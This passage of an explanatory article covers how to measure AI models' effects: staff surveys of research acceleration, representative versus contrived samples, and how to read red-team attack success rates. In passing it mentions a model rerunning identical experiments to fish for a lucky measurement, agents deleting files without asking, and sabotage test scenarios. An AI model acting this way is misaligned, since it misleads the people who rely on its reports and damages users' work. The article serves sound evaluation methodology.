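| Current work acceleration | How much longer last week's work would have taken without AI |
| Share of work done by AI | What fraction of the output, such as lines of code, came from the model |

The same "4×" represents a much smaller gain in output under some of these meanings than under others. Having four times as many staff accomplishes less than having the existing staff work four times as fast, because some work has to happen in sequence and larger groups need more coordination. An employee might also report 4× because a model writes three quarters of the code, even if instructing the model and checking its work took as long as writing the code would have.

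Greenblatt estimates how much serial acceleration would speed up AI progress as a whole. He attributes about two thirds of that progress to better algorithms and one third to using more computing power for training. Faster staff improve only the algorithms, and even there they have to share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. If $s$ is the serial acceleration, he gets

$$\text{speed of AI progress} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,s^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

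| Serial acceleration | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|
| 1.55× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 1.8× |
| 5.3× | 2.0× |
| 40× | 5.4× |

Anthropic's current threshold for dangerous acceleration is roughly two years of AI progress in one, or 2×. If 4× meant serial acceleration, Anthropic would be close to that threshold. Greenblatt writes that he would then shorten his median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years away to about 1.3 years. He considers this scenario very unlikely. He guesses, with low confidence, that the serial acceleration for Mythos is about 1.55×, and he thinks well-informed employees would give a number closer to 1.5× than to 4×.

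Anthropic also denies that a 4× productivity gain brings it close to the threshold. It argues that a gain on individual tasks doesn't speed up research by the same amount, partly because researchers need computing power to test promising ideas. It estimates that reaching 2× would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 40× gain would make progress more than five times as fast. He therefore suspects either that Anthropic has a very different model of research or that its survey didn't measure serial acceleration.

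The formula is itself uncertain. Greenblatt thinks exponents of 0.3 or 0.7 are also somewhat plausible, which would put the effect of a 4× acceleration anywhere from 1.3× to 2.1×. But the difference between a 1.55× and a 4× acceleration matters at least as much, and a survey with a clearer question could have narrowed that range.

An employee can also be right about their own tasks while the company gains much less. Suppose half of a project's time goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, an employee who thinks mainly of the coding will report a 4× speedup, but the whole project takes 62.5% as long as before, which is only 1.6 times as fast.

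### Perceived and measured gains

Even when a survey question is clear, the answers can be wrong, because nobody observes how long their work would have taken without AI. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial comparing 16 developers' work with and without AI tools, then asked the same developers how much the tools had helped. According to METR, they overestimated the time AI saved by 40 percentage points on average. A developer with that error who believed AI had cut the time by 20% would have taken 20% longer.

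The trial reached everyone in the group it studied, so non-response can't explain the gap. The gap is an example of the staff's own error, the second bracket in the equation at the start of this section. But an auditor shouldn't subtract 40 points from a later survey's result, because the trial was small, the developers used tools from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure.

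METR ran another trial in late 2025, but warns that both trials are hard to interpret. People choose different work when AI makes some tasks quicker. The tasks in a trial are plausibly between what developers would do without AI and what they would do with it, so the measured effect doesn't fully apply to either. Trials may also become more expensive as AI improves, because doing the work without AI then takes relatively longer.

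Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and managers, about AI's effect on their work. It asked how much longer the same tasks would take without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become (value). The median answer was 3× for speed and, depending on how METR phrased the question, between 1.4× and 2× for value.

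METR gives an example of how the two can come apart. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a small website in four hours, a tenth of the working week, and the website would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI has no effect on the rest of the week, the speed-up is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9.$$

This is almost exactly the Mythos figure. But without AI, the researcher would never have spent three weeks on the website and would have used those four hours for other work. If the website is worth twice as much as that other work, the value of the week's output rises by only 10%. METR suspects that respondents in Anthropic's surveys may have reported how much faster AI makes them at their current tasks, which would overstate the gains.

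METR's sample also has serious weaknesses. METR found people through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. About 70% of participants were paid, with payments averaging $200. People who finish a long questionnaire about AI may be unusually interested in AI. The results therefore describe the respondents better than they describe technical workers in general.

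METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made their answers more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect. Their work may also differ from other people's. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean that telling respondents about past errors can improve a survey. However, telling them could also just teach them which answer the researchers expect.

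METR examined the seven people who had reported a gain of 10× or more on at least two measures of value. It found public work to compare with the claims of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others gave descriptions that didn't match what METR believed AI agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of work more than its value. The other two had written too little for METR to judge.

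Consistency between answers is weaker evidence than these checks. Respondents recalled a median gain in value of 1.3× for March 2025, which METR finds broadly consistent with what the developers in its trial perceived at about that time. But those developers had greatly overestimated the effect, so the match suggests that people's impressions are stable but doesn't show that they are correct.

### Evidence that only staff have

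Despite these problems, there may be few alternatives to a staff survey when a model is unreleased. Anthropic's employees began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company described it publicly. METR and others tested the model before the announcement, but no outsider could watch it doing months of ordinary work at Anthropic. Greenblatt, the sharpest critic of the 4× figure, also calls it about the only direct public evidence of how much Mythos was speeding up the company. He regards a careful survey as one of the best ways to measure that effect.

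Staff also see the model do work that no benchmark covers. Among the ways Opus 4.6 and Mythos fell short of an entry-level researcher, they mentioned managing ambiguous tasks over a week and understanding the organisation's priorities. These abilities are hard to test, because a test would have to run for a week within an organisation and involve someone who knows its priorities. Both models had done well on Anthropic's automated research tasks, so the survey provided information that those tests could not.

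Surveys are also cheap and quick. METR sees them as a flawed complement to benchmarks, which cover only a narrow range of tasks, and to trials, which are expensive. They are most useful when respondents give details that someone else can check. Anthropic published several examples of Mythos's failures alongside its judgement about the model. In one, the model ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimisation task, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. Readers can see from this example why a manager would worry about a colleague who behaved this way, which they can't learn from the figure "1 of 18".

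In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos had independently made a major research contribution. The company investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it investigated only positive claims. As with the five respondents for Opus 4.6, this could lower the estimated contribution but not raise it.

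Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the different meanings of productivity than from an unbiased sample of the staff. METR similarly recommends asking managers or researchers who study productivity, since they may see a team's output more clearly than its members do. This makes sense if the aim is to learn about the model, because surveying more people who misunderstand the question doesn't make the answer more accurate.

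But choosing respondents for their knowledge gives the company more control over the result. It could, perhaps unintentionally, pick experts who are known to doubt the model, and outsiders couldn't tell. A random sample protects against this because the company can't influence who is in it. The company can use both methods if it reports the results separately. The random sample would show what the staff think, and a named group of experts would give their own estimates with reasons. If the staff say 4× and the experts say 1.5×, the question needs more work before anyone relies on the answer.

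### Drawing names from the payroll

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 technical employees and wants to know how many think a new model could replace an entry-level researcher. An outside organisation draws 200 names at random from the list of employees and invites only those people. It gives them paid time for the survey and reminds them until nearly all have answered. The table compares this with an open invitation to everyone, assuming 5% of the replies are positive in both cases.

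| | Random draw | Open invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 200 | 1,000 |
| Replied | 180 | 300 |
| Gave a positive answer | 9 | 15 |
| If nobody who failed to reply would have been positive | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| If everybody who failed to reply would have been positive | 14.5% | 71.5% |

The open invitation brings in more replies but gets none from 70% of the staff. The random draw adds sampling error, typically about 1.5 percentage points, but the missing replies could shift the open invitation's result by far more. Either way, a reader needs to know how many people were invited as well as how many replied. The laboratory could also ask all 1,000 people and follow up just as persistently, which would remove the sampling error but take five times the effort.

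If few employees have used the model much, the organisation could sample heavy users at a higher rate and give each of their answers less weight. It should also record how long each person has used the model and with what tools, as METR recommends. People who have had access for two days can answer, but readers may want to see their answers separately.

The questions should describe a particular piece of work without hinting at the answer the company expects. One example is "What is the probability that this model, with three months of work on its tools by two engineers, could do the job of a newly hired researcher for a month?" This is long, but it specifies most of what the Opus 4.6 question left open. People should be able to answer with any percentage. For productivity, METR suggests asking about value, for example how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without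 AI.

A laboratory could also test what people say against what they do. METR asked its respondents how much they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their estimated salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the choice was hypothetical and partly because the employer receives most of the benefit. It suggests making the choice real by taking away some people's access for a month. If the laboratory chose those people at random, it could also compare their output with that of their colleagues.

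Whether to collect names is a harder decision. The first item in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire for its staff, is the respondent's name. Names let researchers contact people again and compare their answers with records of their work. In an earlier study, Anthropic combined a staff survey with interviews and data from Claude Code, its coding tool. But an employee who thinks the company is about to release a dangerous model may not want to say so under their own name. An outside organisation could keep the names and give the company only totals for groups too large to identify anyone.

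If some answers suggest that people misunderstood the question, the organisation can interview respondents again. It should put the same questions to everyone, or to a group picked at random before anyone has seen the answers. The interviewers shouldn't know what each person said the first time, so that they can't steer people towards one answer. Publishing the results from before and after the interviews would show how much the clarification changed them.

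A laboratory can also check percentages later against what happened. The Opus 4.6 question concerned the next three months, so the answer came due in May 2026. One outcome is little evidence of whether a forecast of 10% was sensible. But if a laboratory asks the same people about every new model, and agrees beforehand how to decide who was right, it will gradually learn whether things its staff call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. It could then give more weight to the people whose forecasts have done well.

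## Which claims about a model do not need a representative sample?

A frequency always describes some population, but an evaluator can make other useful claims about a model without knowing what its users send. One example is the claim that a coding agent sometimes deletes files without asking.

| Claim | Example | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The agent can delete files without asking | One case that someone has reproduced |
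| Comparison | It does so more often when the user mentions a deadline | The same tasks with and without the deadline, assigned at random |
| Frequency | It does so in 0.2% of coding sessions | A probability sample of those sessions, or a defensible model of how the sample relates to them |
| Never | It won't do so in any session | A reason why it can't, such as having no permission to delete |

### What one case proves

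A language model gives almost every string of text some probability, so nearly any output is possible. A claim that a model can behave in some way is therefore more useful if it states the context and how likely the behavior is in that context. Suppose an agent deletes files in 3 of 10 runs from one ordinary starting situation. The 95% confidence interval for the probability of deletion in that situation is about 7% to 65%. This interval is valid even if the situation was hand-picked, but it doesn't estimate how many users will encounter a similar one.

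Reproducing the case matters because a single case could come from a grader's mistake or a fault in the test software. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if the procedure would produce a false case 1% of the time, a reproduced case multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 100. A test that finds no case leaves those odds almost unchanged if the behaviour is rare enough.

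### The case against representative samples

In *In Defense of External Invalidity*, the psychologist Douglas Mook (1983) objected to critics who dismissed experiments for using unusual people in artificial settings. He argued that many experimenters only want to test a prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, and that even an artificial finding can be interesting because it shows "what can occur, even if it rarely does". Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are an example. Hardly anyone is ever told by a scientist to give a stranger electric shocks, but it was still important to learn that many ordinary people would do it.

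Contrived safety tests can be valuable for the same reason. If a developer believes that training has removed any tendency to sabotage, one far-fetched scenario in which the model sabotages its user refutes that belief. But *Promises and Perils of Experimentation* limits the defence to experiments that test a theory. When researchers want to document a phenomenon or advise policymakers, it matters whether the results hold outside the laboratory. The same sabotage scenario can refute the developer's belief and later appear in a report to a regulator, who will want to know how often such sabotage happens.

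The epidemiologists Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch made a more sweeping argument in *Why representativeness should be avoided* (2013). They accept that opinion polls and some public-health work need representative samples, but they don't consider representativeness a reasonable aim for a scientific study. Immunologists, for example, deliberately choose hamsters that are very unlike hamsters in general. Scientists generalise by working out which conditions matter. In the paper's example, someone who has learned to make fire by rubbing wood needs to know that the wood must be dry, but can ignore its size and shape.

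*Applying results from clinical trials* illustrates the difference with tranexamic acid, a drug that doctors give to injured patients to reduce bleeding. Researchers who want to know whether the drug works can run a randomised trial on patients who aren't representative of trauma patients. To find out what proportion of trauma patients receive it, they would do better to survey a representative sample, and the answer would apply only to the place and time of the survey.

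An evaluator can run the equivalent of the trial on hand-written prompts. Suppose they write 400 coding tasks and toss a coin for each to decide whether to mention a deadline. The agent deletes files in 24 of the 200 tasks with a deadline (12%) and 8 of the 200 without (4%). The difference of 8 points is about three times its standard error. This calculation relies on the coin tosses, so it holds however the evaluator chose the tasks. The evaluator could also run every task both with and without the deadline, whereas a doctor can't both treat a patient and leave them untreated at the same time.

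The result is the deadline's effect on those 400 tasks. In real use, the agent might delete files in only 0.1% of sessions without a deadline, and adding 8 points to that would be absurd. *Applying results from clinical trials* recommends carrying over the ratio of the two risks instead, which would triple the 0.1% to 0.3%. In medicine, knowledge of how the drug works helps to justify that step. Researchers understand much less about why a deadline changes a model's behaviour, so before using the ratio, the evaluator should check whether a deadline also triples the risk on quite different kinds of task.

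### When a comparison reverses

Andreas Stang and Karl-Heinz Jöckel replied to the epidemiologists that representative samples do help when an effect varies between groups. Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014) answered in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups* that a researcher who expects such variation should design the study to examine each group. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* notes a related argument for using several unrepresentative samples instead of one representative sample, which is that pooling everyone can hide an effect that appears in a single group.

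The following two models illustrate both positions.

| | Model A misbehaves | Model B misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Casual chats | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Coding tasks | 4% | 2% |
| 95% chats, 5% coding | 0.30% | 0.58% |
| 50% chats, 50% coding | 2.05% | 1.25% |

Suppose an evaluator can give the same 2,000 prompts to both models. If the prompts match a service where coding is 5% of use, only 100 are coding tasks. Model A would misbehave in about four of those and model B in about two, a difference far too small to detect. With 1,000 coding prompts and 1,000 chat prompts, the expected counts for coding are 40 and 20. The comparison for chats becomes somewhat less precise, but the evaluator now has a good chance of finding that B misbehaves less on coding tasks. Rothman and colleagues are right that a representative sample is a poor way to make this kind of comparison.

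Choosing one model for everyone is a different problem, because it depends on the mix. A is safer on the service with 5% coding, and B is safer where coding makes up half of the use. If $c$ is the share of coding, the two rates are equal when

$$0.1(1-c) + 4c = 0.5(1-c) + 2c,$$

which gives $c = 1/6$, or about 17%. A company therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of its mix. If it believes that coding is 5% of its use, it could be wrong by a factor of three and would still be right to choose A.

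If two models face the same mix of chats and coding tasks, one with a lower rate in both groups is safer whatever that mix is, and the company can compare them without weights. The mix has to be the same for both. A third model that misbehaves in 0.1% of chats and 1.5% of coding tasks has a lower rate than B in both groups, but if half of its traffic is coding, its overall rate is 0.80%, and it will look worse than B does on a service with 5% coding. The order of two models could also reverse from one kind of task to another within a group, since "coding tasks" include both explaining an error message and reorganising a company's database.

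### Two tests that agree

Rankings might still hold when the prompts change if some models are better than others at nearly everything. Sheahan and Carroll found some support for this when they ranked models from four developers on WildChat prompts. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flag replies containing anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. They then compared their ranking with published scores from Petri, an auditing tool that uses scenarios designed to provoke serious misconduct. Eleven models had both scores, although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the names on the Petri chart from release dates. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973, where 1 would mean identical orders, and placed 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

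This agreement is surprising because the WildChat prompts are mostly short, ordinary chats and Petri's scenarios are elaborate fictions. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is correct. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to high stakes. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common failures, such as made-up facts or excessive compliance, in which case the agreement is little evidence of how models behave when the stakes are high. Researchers could test this by ranking the models only on Petri's most serious categories, such as undermining oversight, and checking whether the order still matches WildChat's.

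Another concern is that the judge is an OpenAI model grading OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may be "marking its own homework", since those models share similar policies. When they regraded all 15 models in their study with o3, only 5 of the 105 pairs changed order, which shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular judge. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

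Neither test measures real use. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5-series models would do better in production, and they were right 63.9% of the time on average, which is better than guessing but well below agreement on 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked five OpenAI models separately for each kind of failure, and the average rank correlation between WildChat and production was 0.57.

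The weaker results probably come from comparing models that are more alike. Rates estimated from WildChat are typically wrong by a factor of two or more. An error that large rarely matters if one model misbehaves ten times as often as another, but it can easily reverse their order if the true rates differ by only a fifth. A customer could reasonably rely on a WildChat ranking to choose between a very careless model and a very careful one, but a developer deciding whether a new release is safer than the model it replaces usually has to compare models with similar rates.

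### Why no sample can show "never"

A single reproduced case refutes the claim that a model never does something, but no number of clean results can prove it. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, calculates how much a clean result is worth by comparing two hypotheses about the rate of harm, an elevated rate $p_1$ and an acceptable rate $p_0$. If $n$ independent prompts produce no harm, the odds in favour of the elevated rate are multiplied by

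$$\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n}.$$

AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table shows how strongly a test of that size with no failures favours the lower of two failure rates.

| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | Odds in favour of the acceptable rate improve by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.03 |

A modest benchmark is therefore good evidence about common failures but almost worthless for rare ones. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur also points out that when the elevated rate is 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed harm. This is not very surprising, because a 1% rate would produce about five harmful replies in 520, so seeing only one also favours the lower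 rate, though less strongly.

These calculations test only whether one rate is twice as high as another. To show that a model never does something, a developer would have to rule out every rate above zero, including on prompts that attackers haven't invented yet. That requires an argument for why the behaviour can't happen. For example, an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whatever anyone types, unless it can get around the restriction. Engineers can look for ways around it by inspecting and attacking the permission system, which is much simpler than the model.

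A claim about a model's past behaviour is easier to establish when every conversation can be checked, because no sample is needed. If a company grades every conversation from September without error and finds no case of a behaviour, that behaviour never happened in September.

### How to read a red-team report

A *red team* is a group of people, or sometimes models, who search a system for weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says their main advantage over benchmarks is that they can adapt to the system they are testing and look for its worst behaviour. This freedom also means that their results can't be used to estimate how often the system misbehaves. A good red team drops attacks that fail and pursues those that work, so the share of its attempts that succeed depends on how it spent its time.

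Red teams often publish an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that elicited the unwanted behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such a rate estimates something definite only if the team specifies what counts as success, which distribution of harmful goals the attacks represent, and what resources the attacker has. Without these, two rates may be as hard to compare as one drug's two-year survival rate and another's three-year rate. Suppose an attack works on 5% of attempts. A team that counts single attempts will report 5%, while a team that makes 50 independent attempts per goal and counts the goal as achieved if any of them works will report 92% for the same attack on the same model.

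Neither figure is the rate at which users receive harmful replies. If one conversation in a million contains a single attempt at this attack, the attack adds 0.05 harmful replies per million conversations. The developer needs real traffic to learn how often people try it. Attack results may not even show whether a rate is rising or falling, as OpenAI found with its difficult prompts.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that changing the type of risk named in a red team's instructions shifted the results about as much as changing the model under test. If a client asks a team to look for privacy leaks, the team may find no cases of the model helping with fraud simply because nobody tried to get that help. The paper concludes that such an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", and that a success rate can't be interpreted without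 the instructions.

A failed attack can be informative if the team has a known record. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts in a test for harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If a campaign succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, the developer learns nothing from its failure, however high its success rate. To find out which kind of campaign it has, the developer would need to try it on models it already knows to be safe or unsafe, and few red teams publish such results.

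Successful attacks are easier to interpret. A team might report that "two people with no inside access found a prompt in six hours that reveals another customer's address in 7 of 10 attempts". This shows that the leak exists, how reliably the prompt triggers it, and that an attacker with similar skills could need as little as six hours to find it. After the developer fixes the leak, the team can run the same prompt on the repaired model and spend another six hours looking for a new one. If the same people work under the same instructions and definition of success, the time they need gives a rough comparison of the two versions, though they will have learned from the first attempt.
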